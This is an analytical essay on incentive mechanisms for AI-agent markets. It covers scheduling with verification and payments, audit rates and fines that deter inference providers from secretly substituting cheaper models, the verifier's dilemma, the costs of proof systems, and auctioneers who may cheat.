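Gao and Zhang (2022), in *On Scheduling Mechanisms Beyond the Worst Case*, write the rule for n machines as a single formula. If t₁ is the shortest declared time, machine k gets the task with probability

pₖ = (1/tₖ) ∫₀^{t₁} ∏_{i≠k} (1 − x/tᵢ) dx.

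A machine's expected work is tₖpₖ. For every machine except the fastest, the product includes the factor 1 − x/t₁, and all the other factors are at most 1, so each such machine's expected work is at most t₁/2. The fastest machine's expected work is at most t₁, so the total is at most t₁(n + 1)/2.

Koutsoupias proves that no rule that makes honesty best can guarantee a lower ratio. Suppose two machines need 1 hour and all the others are extremely slow. A rule that treats machines alike has to give each fast machine the task about half the time, so each expects about half an hour of work. Honesty is best only if neither could reduce its expected work by pretending to be extremely slow, so a machine that declares an extremely long time must also expect at least about half an hour. When only one machine is fast, each of the n − 1 slow machines therefore adds at least about half an hour to the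 fast machine's hour, for a total of at least about (n + 1)/2 hours. Koutsoupias also shows that treating machines differently doesn't help.

For several tasks, the client can apply the rule to each task separately. Koutsoupias shows that this keeps the makespan within a factor of n(n + 1)/2 of the optimum. In *The Anarchy of Scheduling Without Money*, Giannakopoulos, Koutsoupias and Kyropoulou (2018) reduce the factor to n with a different rule. With ten machines, the best possible factor is therefore between 5.5 and 10.

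Giannakopoulos and colleagues also show that much of this loss comes from requiring honest reports. With payments, a designer loses nothing by considering only strategy-proof mechanisms, because the client can build each owner's best strategy into the rules. This doesn't hold when an owner has to work for the time it declares. Giannakopoulos and colleagues therefore design a rule for one task that allows false reports. When two declared times are close but not equal, the task usually goes to the machine with the longer one. The slower machine's owner therefore has reason to declare a clearly longer time, and the faster machine almost always gets the task. In any stable situation where each owner makes a single definite report, the expected makespan can be as little as 1% above the optimum.

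For one task, then, verification alone is nearly enough if owners settle into such a situation, but the language models that misjudged even a second-price auction may not do so. For many tasks, the rule still guarantees only a factor of about n.

The bound of (n + 1)/2 is also pessimistic in practice, because it describes the case of one fast machine among many extremely slow ones. Gao and Zhang show that when the machines' times are independent and follow the same distribution, the average ratio for total working time approaches a constant as the number of machines grows. If the times are spread evenly between 1 and 2 hours, their formula gives about 1.44.

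### Payments after the work is done

Nisan and Ronen reach the shortest makespan by combining payments with verification. The client assigns the tasks based on the reports, observes how long each task actually takes, and only then pays the owners. Each payment has two parts:

- The compensation equals the time the owner's machine actually worked.
- The bonus is minus the makespan, which the client calculates from this owner's actual times and the other owners' declared times.

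The compensation cancels the owner's cost, so its profit equals the bonus. The table shows A's profit in the example if B reports honestly.

| What A does | Schedule | Makespan | Compensation | Bonus | A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly and works normally | A does task 1, B does task 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Claims 10 hours for task 1 | A does task 2, B does task 1 | 3 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
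| Reports honestly but takes 2.5 hours | A does task 1, B does task 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |

In the second row, the client never discovers the lie, because the task for which A claimed 10 hours went to B and the client could not time A on it. The lie is unprofitable because it leads to a worse schedule, which lowers A's bonus.

The same reasoning works in general. An owner's profit is the negative of the makespan that results from its true speeds and the others' declared speeds. If the owner reports honestly and works at full speed, the client picks the schedule that minimizes this makespan, so no other report can earn it more, whatever the other owners declare.

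This mechanism needs both verification and payment. If the client couldn't time the work, it would have to base the compensation on declared times. A could then claim 2 hours for task 1. The schedule and the bonus would stay the same, but A would receive compensation of 2 for 1 hour of work, and its profit would rise from −2 to −1. If the client could time the work but not pay, A would go back to claiming 10 hours for both tasks and do nothing.

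VCG payments can't replace the timing. They align an owner's interests with the client's when the client wants to minimise total working time, because the owner already bears the cost of its own machine's time and the payment makes it take account of everyone else's. But when the goal is a short makespan, an owner cares too much about its own time, including time spent on work that doesn't delay the last task. The compensation removes the owner's cost, but the client can calculate the right amount only if it knows how long the machine really worked.

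A profit of −2 would give A no reason to take part. Nisan and Ronen describe versions in which honest owners never lose money. One way is to add to each owner's payment the makespan that the other machines could achieve alone, which doesn't depend on that owner's report. B alone would need 5 hours, so A's profit becomes 5 − 2 = 3. A alone would need 3 hours, so B's profit becomes 3 − 2 = 1. The client then pays a total of 7 for 3 hours of work. Nisan and Ronen also show that versions of their mechanism can work within a limited budget.

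### When payments alone are enough

The need for verification depends on what the client wants. If the client wants to minimise total machine time, the separate auctions find the best assignment without verification. In the example with ten tasks, giving them all to the first machine saves 9 minutes of machine time but delays the finish by almost 9 hours. That is the right choice for a client that cares only about computing costs.

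With a single task, the makespan equals the total working time, so one second-price auction is again enough. The table gives the best known worst-case ratios. Those for verification alone cover only rules that make honesty the best strategy.

| Safeguards | Makespan with many tasks | Total working time, or a single task |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | no upper limit | no upper limit |
| Payments only | n without random choices; (n + 1)/2 with them, for seven or more machines | 1 |
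| Verification only | between (n + 1)/2 and n | (n + 1)/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Giannakopoulos and colleagues write that all their algorithms minimise total working time, which conflicts with the last column. The claim can't be right for the algorithm that makes honesty the best strategy. With a single task, minimising total working time also minimises the makespan, so that algorithm would have a makespan ratio of 1, which Koutsoupias's lower bound rules out.

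The need for verification also depends on what the owners know. Christodoulou and colleagues point out that payments alone can achieve the shortest makespan if each machine has a single speed for every task. The large losses arise when a machine's speed can vary from task to task in ways the client doesn't know. Language models fit this description fairly well, because a model may be quick at translation and slow at repairing software. But a client that has hired the same agents many times may be able to predict their running times. Anastasiadis and colleagues cite mechanisms that use such predictions and, when they are accurate, stay within a constant factor of the optimum.

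Welfare in Guo's marketplace is a sum over tasks, so the scheduling results don't show that such a market needs verification. They would become relevant if clients also cared about deadlines.

### Different kinds of verification

In the table, "verification" refers to two powers. In Koutsoupias's model, the client can make a machine work for as long as its owner declared. In Nisan and Ronen's model, the client can only observe the actual time, but it can base payments on what it observes. Koutsoupias notes that this second power is much stronger, because a large enough fine would hold owners to their reports anyway. Without payments, however, observing the time would leave the client no better off than with neither safeguard.

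A fairer comparison would use the same kind of verification throughout. Koutsoupias's kind works, because Ferraioli and Ventre's combination of monitoring and payments also reaches the shortest makespan. So both monitoring and payments are still needed to guarantee that result, at least among rules that make honesty the best strategy.

Greco and Scarcello (2012) write in *Mechanisms for Fair Allocation Problems* that many other mechanisms with verification rely on threatening to punish liars. They object that a mismatch between a report and a later check may have an innocent cause, and that people are unlikely to accept punishment without clear proof of bad intent. Nisan and Ronen's mechanism partly avoids this problem because it doesn't have to establish that anyone lied. If a fault makes B take 4 hours over task 2, A's profit stays at −2 because A's bonus uses B's declared time, but B's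 profit falls from −2 to −4 even though the fault was bad luck.

Timing also has to count only the hours spent on the task. Suppose A finishes task 1 in 1 hour, then uses its machine for another customer for an hour before returning the result. The makespan is still 2, so A's bonus doesn't change, but the client pays compensation for 2 hours. A gains an extra 1 from the delay, plus whatever the other customer pays.

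Computation substitution is a more serious problem for AI agents. Nisan and Ronen assume that no machine can finish a task faster than its true time. But if B secretly ran a smaller model that took 1 hour instead of 2, the makespan would fall to 1 and B's profit would rise from −2 to −1. The bonus would encourage this substitution. A client that used this mechanism to buy model inference would have to check the computation or the result as well as the time.

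### Finding the best schedule

The ratio of 1 also assumes that the client can find the best schedule. Finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large set of tasks. A computer can easily try all 59,049 ways to assign 10 tasks to 3 machines, but with 100 tasks and 10 machines there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, which is too many to try.

When the reports are known to be honest, a fast algorithm can get within a factor of 2 of the shortest possible makespan. But Nisan and Ronen warn that replacing the best schedule with an approximate one usually destroys the incentive to be honest. Suppose the client uses their payments but gives each task to the fastest machine, with ties going to A. If A reports honestly, it gets both tasks, the makespan is 3 and A's profit is −3. If A lies and claims 2.1 hours for task 2, B gets that task, the makespan falls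 to 2 and A's profit rises to −2.

This particular lie improves the schedule. But if several owners try to correct the algorithm at once, each has to guess what the others will report, and the result could be worse than the original schedule. For a restricted version of the problem, Nisan and Ronen found a fast mechanism that gets as close to the optimum as the client likes. They left open whether any fast mechanism with verification can guarantee a ratio better than n for the general problem.

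## Buying model inference: audits, fines and proofs

A client who buys inference pays a provider to run a trained model on the client's input. If the client has access to the promised model, it can re-run some of the jobs and penalise the provider when the answers don't match. Timing the work helps little, because a provider that substitutes a smaller model will usually finish sooner than it would with the promised one.

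### How many jobs to audit

Suppose the client pays P for each job, and the provider can save s by running a cheaper model. Once the client has the answers, it re-runs a randomly chosen fraction α of the jobs. If it finds a substitution, it withholds the payment for that job and collects a fine F.

A provider that substitutes gains s for certain and loses P + F with probability α. It therefore does best to run the promised model if

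α(P + F) ≥ s.

If P is 1 and s is 0.2, the client has to audit at least this often:

| Fine | Smallest audit rate that deters substitution |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 19 | 1% |

In this market, audits are the verification and penalties are the incentive mechanism. The deterrence condition multiplies the audit rate by the penalty, so the client can reduce one by increasing the other, but nothing deters the provider if either is zero. The fine can be zero only because the client can still penalize the provider by withholding payment. If there is no fine and the client has paid with nonrefundable credit, even auditing every job wouldn't deter the provider.

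All this assumes the client can't judge the answers. If it can, paying by results may deter substitution without audits, as in the two-provider market.

### Errors and uncollectable fines

Checks make mistakes. Let φ be the probability that a check wrongly accuses an honest provider, and β the probability that it misses a substitution. An honest provider then loses αφ(P + F) on average, and a provider that substitutes loses α(1 − β)(P + F). The condition becomes

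α(1 − β − φ)(P + F) ≥ s.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured these error rates for two tests in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They set up six endpoints, addresses where a program can send requests to a model, and three secretly ran a different model from the one advertised.

The first test, LLMmap, sends an endpoint chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutions. The second, model equality testing, checks whether the answers follow the same statistical distribution as the official model's. It wrongly flagged 4.7% of honest endpoints and missed 18.7% of substitutions. With a fine of 3, the necessary audit rate rises from 5% to 5.4% with the first test and 6.5% with the second. Both tests examine many answers at once, so a "job" here means all the work the provider does between two possible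 tests, and P, F and s are the amounts for that whole period.

An honest provider's average loss from false accusations is φs/(1 − β − φ), or about 0.0065 per job with LLMmap. The average doesn't depend on the size of the fine, because clients audit less often when the fine is larger. But a larger fine makes the loss less predictable. With a fine of 19, an honest provider would lose 20 about once in 3,000 jobs, which could ruin a small firm.

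The client must also be able to collect the fine. If the provider has only 0.5 to lose besides its payment, the audit rate must be at least 13%, however large the fine in the contract. Zhang and colleagues looked for the operators of 17 services that resell access to well-known models. Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had closed by the time of writing. A client has little chance of fining such an operator, who could also reopen under a new name.

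A deposit solves this problem if the client or the marketplace holds it until the audits are over. For 1,000 jobs with a 5% audit rate and a fine of 3, the deposit should be at least about 150. A provider that substitutes on every job saves 200 and loses about 50 in withheld payments, so fines must remove the remaining gain of 150.

### A bound that leaves out deterrence

Read as a loss per task, Guo's bound for "selective verification", in which the client demands proofs for a random fraction α of the tasks, is

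(ε + (1 − α)Δ + αe^−κ) V_max.

With Guo's values of ε = 0.16 for false bids and Δ = 0.1 for the drop in competence, and a negligible chance e^−κ of a forged proof, the bound gives:

| Fraction checked | Bound on the loss, as a share of V_max |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.16 |

Guo writes that checking 30% of tasks minimises the loss, but the bound keeps falling until the client checks everything. The thesis also presents it as an advantage that checking 30% retains 92% of the welfare under full verification (0.77 out of 0.84), but by the same calculation a client who checks nothing retains 88%.

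Guo's procedure penalises agents that fail a check, but the formula assumes that providers substitute on every task the client doesn't check, whatever the penalty. With a payment of 1 and a saving of 0.2, however, checking 30% of tasks makes substitution unprofitable even without a fine. The loss would be 0.16, the same as with full verification. A 5% audit rate and a fine of 3 would achieve this too.

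Without deterrence, checking would achieve even less than the formula suggests. When a task fails its check, the procedure records the lower quality and penalises the agent but doesn't redo the task, so the client still has the bad answer and catching the substitution recovers none of the loss.

The procedure, Algorithm 5 in the thesis, has its own formula for the best fraction to check:

α* = (Δ − e^−κ) / (Δ + c(Δ − e^−κ)),

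where c is the cost of verification. Since e^−κ is practically zero, Δ cancels and α* is 1/(1 + c). At Guo's cost of 128, that is about 0.008, almost 40 times lower than 0.3. It is also the same whether substitution slightly worsens the answer or makes it useless.

This formula is supposed to minimise

[(1 − α)Δ + αe^−κ] / max(1 − αc, ε₀),

where ε₀ is a small positive number that keeps the denominator above zero. It doesn't. As α rises from zero, the denominator shrinks much faster than the numerator, so the expression grows. At 0.008 it is already far higher than with no checks. Once the denominator reaches ε₀, the cost of further checks no longer counts, and the expression falls almost to zero at α = 1. The thesis therefore implies three different answers: 0.3 in the text, 0.008 from the formula and 1 from the expression it is meant to minimise. None of them depends on the payment, the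 fine or the provider's saving.

Guo's additional rule, meant to check valuable tasks more often, has no effect because the minimum rate it sets for task j, α*Vⱼ/V_max, is never higher than the α* that already applies to every task.

### Checkers who stop checking

Some systems let anyone carry out the audits, with a bounty for each substitution proved. If an audit costs 0.5 and the bounty is 5, auditing covers its cost only when at least one job in ten involves a substitution. If substitutions are rarer than that, auditors lose money and leave, and providers can start substituting again.

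This problem is known as the verifier's dilemma. Luu and colleagues described it in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* (2015), a study of blockchains such as Ethereum, where participants are supposed to check one another's computations but can save time by skipping the check.

In the example, the market settles where neither side gains by changing its behaviour. Providers substitute on 10% of jobs, just often enough to make checking worthwhile. With a fine of 3, checkers audit 5% of jobs, which is just enough to remove the profit from substitution.

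Raising the fine to 19 means checkers need to audit only 1% of jobs to keep providers indifferent, but it leaves the substitution rate in this market at 10%. That rate depends only on the cost of a check and the size of the bounty, so to reduce it, the client has to make checks cheaper or the bounty larger.

A client can avoid the dilemma by committing to an audit rate in advance and keeping to it, but once substitution has stopped, every audit looks like a waste of money.

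In *GaleStorm™*, Young, Teske and Thornton propose a system in which AI agents audit automated decisions about medical bills and digital assets. When they simulated a market that relied on bounties alone, fraud and checking rose and fell in cycles, like prey and predator populations. Checkers left because there was less fraud, and fraud then returned.

Young and colleagues suggest two remedies. The organisation that benefits most from catching fraud, such as an insurer, could keep checking even when it finds nothing. Participants could also pay a subscription that funds the checks. They conclude that, with these measures and suitable settings, honesty becomes each participant's best strategy. Their evidence is a simulation they designed, and they have not yet evaluated the full system.

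They also calculate that a checker breaks even if about 27% of its formal challenges succeed. But it first has to find bills worth challenging, which takes more work when fraud is rare.

*Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy et al., 2008) analyses two other remedies used together. The client gives the same job to several contractors and rewards one that catches another cheating. The contractors then check one another as part of their paid work. With language models, this could fail if all the providers substitute the same cheap model, because their answers would agree.

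Truebit, a 2017 design for outsourcing computations from a blockchain, occasionally makes a provider submit a wrong answer and pays a jackpot to whoever finds it. This gives checkers a reason to keep looking even if no provider cheats. If a check costs 0.5 and one job in 1,000 contains a planted error, the jackpot has to be at least 500 to cover the cost of checking. The system then pays an average of at least 0.5 per checked job, so planting errors keeps checkers in the market but doesn't make their work cheaper.

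### How often providers substitute

The best recent evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who studied "shadow APIs". These services sell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where they get it, often in countries where the model's owner doesn't sell access. Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers.

They tested three of the more popular services between September and December 2025, with eight models on each. On 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), LLMmap identified a different model from the one advertised:

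| Advertised model | Model that LLMmap identified | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason before answering | 2 |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A particular version of DeepSeek-V3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | 2 |
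| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 |

Only six of the 11 mismatches point to a clearly weaker model. A provider that wants to save money has no reason to replace GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, so the mismatch that suggests this swap may be an error or have some other cause.

The two GPT-5 results are also doubtful. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students, these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. A model as small as GLM-4-9B would probably do much worse. LLMmap may have detected a real difference but matched it to the wrong model on its list.

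If the 3% false-alarm rate from the controlled test also applies here, 24 endpoints should produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so most of the mismatches are probably real differences. But that rate comes from only six test endpoints, and a fingerprint can't show whether the operator intended to deceive anyone.

The 46% isn't an estimate for the whole market either. Zhang and colleagues chose the three services for their popularity and range of models, and they don't extend the result to the other 14. They used the model owners' own services as the baseline, so the study provides no evidence about whether those owners substitute models.

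Established providers look better in *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026), a comparison of 78 endpoints. Nineteen of them serve the same open model, gpt-oss-120B. Thirteen of those run it at full precision, with 16 bits for each number, and six use a compressed version, usually with 8 bits (FP8), which takes less memory and computing.

Gao and colleagues compared each endpoint's outputs with those of a full-precision reference, where a score of 100 means no difference. The full-precision endpoints averaged 99.7 and the compressed ones 92.1, which suggests that the method could expose hidden compression. The providers had labelled all six compressed endpoints with terms such as "FP8", "Turbo" or "Fast", so the result isn't evidence that they hide compression, although Gao and colleagues describe it as detecting undisclosed compression. A customer might not know that "Turbo" means lower precision,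 but Gao and colleagues themselves treat such labels as honest disclosure. The average of 99.7 also suggests that the endpoints sold at full precision mostly delivered it.

### How much quality the client loses

The compressed versions of gpt-oss-120B scored 9 percentage points lower than the full-precision ones on AIME 2025 and 5.5 points lower on MATH-500, another mathematics test. Gao and colleagues give the largest AIME gap between any two of the 19 endpoints as 9.5 points in their results table but 12.5 in their introduction.

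Compression does less harm to some other models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that FP8 barely changed the scores of Llama-3-70B, which got 35.6% on a mathematics test with or without it. The score of the much smaller Llama-3-8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on the same test.

The losses on shadow APIs were sometimes far greater. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. Across the medical and legal tests, the three services scored an average of 15 to 17 points below the official ones. On science and mathematics, the average gaps ranged from 2.6 to 9.8 points.

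The size of the gap also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues directly tested Qwen2.5-7B, the suspected replacement for GPT-4o-mini. It scored 43% on a set of hard science questions, close to GPT-4o-mini's 45%, but only 3% on AIME 2025, where GPT-4o-mini scored 14%. A client who tested the service on the science questions would probably not notice the substitution.

Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a service's price and its drop in accuracy, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out. One service charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but LLMmap identified the model it supplied as a different one.

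The medical result also shows a gap in the checks. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, so the right model was probably running. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had turned off or shortened the model's reasoning to save money. For the client, that would be computation substitution as much as using a smaller model, but a test of the model's identity doesn't detect it. The contract has to specify the settings as well as the model, and the client has to check both.

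### What a client can detect

Cai and colleagues tested how well a client could detect substitution by a provider that tries to hide it. They did not measure how often providers do this.

Cai and colleagues first trained programs to tell a compressed model's answers from those of the original. The programs were right about half the time, which is no better than chance. For a test like that, 1 − β − φ is zero, so no fine or audit rate can deter the provider. In earlier research that they cite, similar programs were right about 98% of the time when telling apart models from different families.

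Asking the model what it is doesn't help much either. Models often identify their family correctly, but rarely their exact size or precision. A provider can also tell the model to claim another identity, though some models have occasionally contradicted the instruction.

Model equality testing could detect a compressed version of a large Llama model when that version produced all the answers. When it produced only 20% of them, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, as often as it flagged an honest one. A provider can therefore substitute the compressed model on one job in five with almost no extra risk of detection by this test. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) presents a test for this kind of mixing that estimates what share of requests a service sends to another model.

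A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and use the promised model only for those. Re-running ordinary jobs guards against both tricks. The provider has to choose a model before it learns which jobs the client will check, and mixing models doesn't help because each job run on a substitute carries its own risk of being caught.

However, re-running a job doesn't conclusively show whether the provider was honest. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to commercial services and ran the same models themselves, with random choices turned off. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. A client who fined every mismatch would therefore fine honest providers.

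The most sensitive comparison uses the probabilities that the model assigned to each word or word fragment. These can reveal even whether the model was compressed, but they vary somewhat between machines, and some providers don't disclose them. The client also needs its own copy of the model. If the model is secret, as GPT-5 is, the client can only compare the provider's answers with ones bought from the official service, which may not be available in its country.

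### What proofs cost

A cryptographic proof doesn't require the client to have the model, but it takes a lot of computation. Guo argues that this is unavoidable. A neural network mostly multiplies and adds, which takes little computation to prove, but it also applies non-linear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. According to the thesis, proving one such operation takes at least 128 times as much computation as proving one linear operation, and about 147 times as much in practice. Guo cites measurements between 110 and 190.

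The figure of 128 is for a proof system that uses 128-bit numbers and a provider with only realistic amounts of computing power. It refers to the length of the proof, although Guo uses it to estimate running time.

The derivation of this minimum has a flaw. It starts from a lemma that a proof for n operations must have length at least on the order of n × C/128, where C is the number of logic gates one operation needs. A ReLU needs about 128 gates, so the lemma gives a minimum of order n, but the theorem claims order 128n. The measurements may still be right, but the lemma doesn't rule out better proof systems that improve on them.

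Guo's use of the ratio has a second problem. The ratio compares one non-linear operation with one linear operation, but a network has far more linear ones. In a layer where each unit has 4,096 inputs, there are 4,096 multiplications for each ReLU. Even if proving a ReLU took 128 times as much computation as proving a multiplication, the ReLUs would add only about 3% to the computation needed to prove that layer.

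Guo nevertheless multiplies the running time of the whole model by about 128, which turns a 10-second answer into 22 minutes. The ratio doesn't support this calculation or the earlier estimate, based on the same factor, that a task has to be worth 12,800 times its computing cost to justify a proof.

Measurements of complete systems are a better guide. The Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* reports figures for zkLLM, a zero-knowledge system whose proofs don't reveal the model's weights. A proof for Llama-2-7B takes 388 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check. If the model takes one second to answer, producing the proof takes almost 400 times as long. For a model with 13 billion parameters, producing a proof takes about 15 minutes.

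Offchain Labs, the company that developed the Arbitrum blockchain network, proposed a much faster check in March 2026:

1. The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights before it sells anything.
2. For each answer, it also sends a fingerprint of all the intermediate values in the computation.
3. The client picks a random point near the output and follows one path back through the network.
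4. The provider reveals the values along that path, and the client checks that each one follows from the values before it and the published weights.

According to the Arbitrum Foundation, this check takes milliseconds, while a full proof takes minutes. The message to the client is larger, however. One path also covers only a tiny part of the computation, so a single check may miss a substitution. But the provider can't know in advance which path the client will choose, and repeated checks make the client more likely to catch a provider that keeps substituting.

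This method still needs a penalty. With a payment of 1, a fine of 3 and a saving of 0.2, a client who checks every answer has to catch at least 5% of substitutions to make substitution unprofitable. The evidence that the method would catch that many is experimental. The researchers tried several attacks, such as reconstructing plausible intermediate values from the output, and none succeeded across millions of paths, but a cleverer attack might. The Arbitrum Foundation also has an interest in the proposal, which it presents as an application of the ideas behind its own network.

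Trusted hardware is another low-overhead option. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on a chip with and without this protection. The protected chip produced 3% less text per second with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% less with a single request. But the provider has to install the hardware and offer signed statements about what the chip ran.

| Check | Cost | What the client learns |
|---|---|---|
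| Fingerprint test | A few dozen questions per test | Which known model the endpoint resembled during the test |
| Re-running a job | About the same as the job | Whether the answer is consistent with the promised model, apart from differences between machines |
| Trusted hardware | 3% to 15% less output in one test | Which program and weights the chip ran, if the chip is secure |
| Random path | Milliseconds | Whether one path is consistent with the published weights |
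| zkLLM proof | 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B | That the computation was correct, except with negligible probability and under cryptographic assumptions |

Even a full proof covers only the computation that the provider promised. If the contract doesn't specify how long the model should reason, a provider could shorten the reasoning and still prove that it ran the right weights.

### When a check is worth its cost

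Deterring a substitution saves the client VΔ, the value of the job times the drop in the probability of success. The provider gives up its saving s, and each job bears an average audit cost of αk, where k is the cost of one check. The client needs an audit rate of s/(P + F), so checking raises total welfare if

VΔ > s + sk/(P + F).

Suppose again that the payment is 1, the saving is 0.2 and the fine is 3, and that running the promised model costs 0.5. The table assumes that the checks make no errors, that a full proof costs 400 times as much as the job, and that a random path catches at least 5% of substitutions.

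| Check | Average cost per job | Smallest VΔ that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Random path on every job | close to 0 | 0.2 |
| Trusted hardware on every job (3% extra) | 0.015 | 0.215 |
| Re-running 5% of jobs | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| Full proof for 5% of jobs | 10 | 10.2 |

If a job is worth 10 to the client and substitution lowers the probability of success by 5 percentage points, VΔ is 0.5, which justifies re-running a few jobs but not full proofs. If the job is worth 1,000, VΔ is 50, which justifies full proofs too, although a cheaper check would deter the provider just as well.

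Full proofs therefore make most sense for valuable jobs where cheaper checks are unavailable, for example because the model is secret and the provider has no trusted hardware. They also suit clients who need certainty about one answer, such as a ruling that an auditor will examine years later. Deterrence makes substitution unprofitable on average, but it doesn't prove that any single answer came from the promised model.

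Proofs are an even more expensive deterrent when fines are hard to collect. Without a fine, the client would have to demand proofs for 20% of jobs, at an average cost of 40 per job.

If VΔ is below 0.2, even a free check is not worthwhile, because the cheaper model saves more than it loses. FP8 compression of Llama-3-70B may well meet this condition for many tasks. The client should then buy the compressed model openly. At a price of 0.85, the provider would earn 0.55 per job, compared with 0.5 for running the full model at a price of 1. The client would also benefit if the loss in quality were worth less than 0.15 to it.

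## Auctions run by an operator who may cheat

In the market for inference, the client chose which jobs to audit and collected the fines itself. Many marketplaces instead have an operator who collects the bids, picks the winner and sets the price. Guo's theorem and the scheduling results assume that whoever runs the mechanism follows its rules, but an operator who keeps part of the money may prefer to break them.

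Suppose an operator sells an hour on a graphics chip in a sealed second-price auction. One agent values the hour at 10 and bids 10, and another bids 6. Under the rules, the first agent wins and pays 6. But only the operator sees both bids, so it can falsely claim that another agent bid 9 and charge the winner 9, earning an extra 3. The winner can't tell that the bid is fake, because it would also pay 9 if another agent had really bid 9.

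Bidding honestly was the right strategy under the announced rules, but with this operator, a bid also affects the price. If the agent had bid 7, it would still have won and would have paid at most 7.

The invented bid only moves money from the agent to the operator, but the market loses value once agents stop bidding honestly. If the first agent distrusts the operator and bids 5, while the second still bids its true value of 6, the second agent gets the hour and the market loses 4 in value. A client that buys work through its own auction has a similar incentive to cheat. If providers bid 5 and 9, the client should pay the winner 9, but it could claim that the second-lowest bid was 6 and pay only 6.

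Auctioneers do cheat in this way. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) quotes a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted charging a trusting customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was considerably lower. It also quotes an industry newsletter reporting that some operators of online advertising auctions raised the minimum price after the bids came in.

### When following the rules pays

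Akbarpour and Li assume that the operator talks to each bidder privately. A bidder sees only its own messages, whether it won, and what it paid. A deviation from the rules is "safe" if everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation, meaning that an honest operator could have produced it with some other set of competing bids. An auction is credible if no safe deviation earns the operator more on average than following the rules.

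A first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, is credible because the operator can't collect more than the highest bid, and the rules already give it that amount. But agents have a reason to bid less than their true values.

An ascending auction is credible for a different reason: the operator never learns the winner's value. Suppose agents' values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the second-last bidder drops out at a price of 6. The operator should now sell at 6. It could pretend that the competitor is still bidding and raise the price to 7, but the remaining agent would stay with a probability of only 3/4. The operator's expected revenue would then be 0.75 × 7 = 5.25, which is less than the 6 it would get by selling now. Akbarpour and Li show that the risk of losing the sale deters fake bids at any price above the best minimum price, even if the operator talks to each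 bidder separately.

They prove that an auction that maximises the operator's expected revenue can have any two of the properties in this table, but not all three:

| Auction, with the best minimum price | One round of sealed bids | Honest bidding is always best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
| First-price | yes | no | yes |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

This trilemma holds when agents' values are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution, and only winners pay. It arises mainly because, with one round of sealed bids, the operator knows every bid before it names a price. If the winner's price depended on the other bids, the operator could charge the highest price that some set of competing bids would justify. A credible sealed-bid auction therefore has to base the winner's price on the winner's bid alone, which gives bidders a reason to bid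 low.

Even the first-price auction is credible only if bidders know what minimum price to expect. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) considers a seller whose cost is private, as an operator's computing costs often are. In the paper's example, two bidders each value an item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. A seller with no cost should accept bids of 1 or 5/3, while a seller with a cost of 0.7 should accept only 2.

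Suppose the seller has no cost and the first bidder offers 5/3. The seller can then tell the second bidder that it will accept only 2. If the second bidder agrees with probability ½, the seller expects ½ × 5/3 + ½ × 2 = 11/6, which is more than 5/3, because it can still take the first offer if the second bidder declines. Neither bidder can detect the trick. Banchio and colleagues show that the seller can prevent it by publicly announcing the minimum price or by holding an ascending auction.

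### Agents that share capacity

*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (Lovén, Gujar and colleagues, 2026) extends the trilemma to markets where agents share equipment. Its running example is a personal AI agent that runs on a phone and buys computing services from a smart building.

Suppose two agents share a server. Either could use 2 units of capacity alone, but together they can use only 3. We can write this as f({1}) = f({2}) = 2 and f({1, 2}) = 3, where f gives the largest total that a group of agents can receive. The possible allocations form a polymatroid if f has three properties:

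- An empty group receives nothing.
- Adding an agent never lowers the total.
- An agent adds no more to a larger group than to a smaller group within it.

The polymatroid is non-modular if some agents compete for capacity. Here, the two agents can use 2 units each but the server has only 3, so they compete for 1 unit. If the server had 4 units, each agent could have its 2 units regardless of the other, and the operator would have no competing bids to lie about.

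Agent 1 bids 10 per unit and agent 2 bids 5. The operator serves the higher bidder first, so agent 1 gets 2 units and agent 2 gets 1. Under VCG, agent 1 pays 5, because agent 2 loses one unit worth 5. Agent 2 pays nothing because it takes no units from agent 1.

Now the operator pretends that agent 2 bid 6. The allocation stays the same, but agent 1 pays 6. Agent 1 sees only that it received 2 units for 6, which is what it would see if agent 2 had really bid 6. The operator didn't have to invent a bidder, so checking that every bidder exists would not expose the lie.

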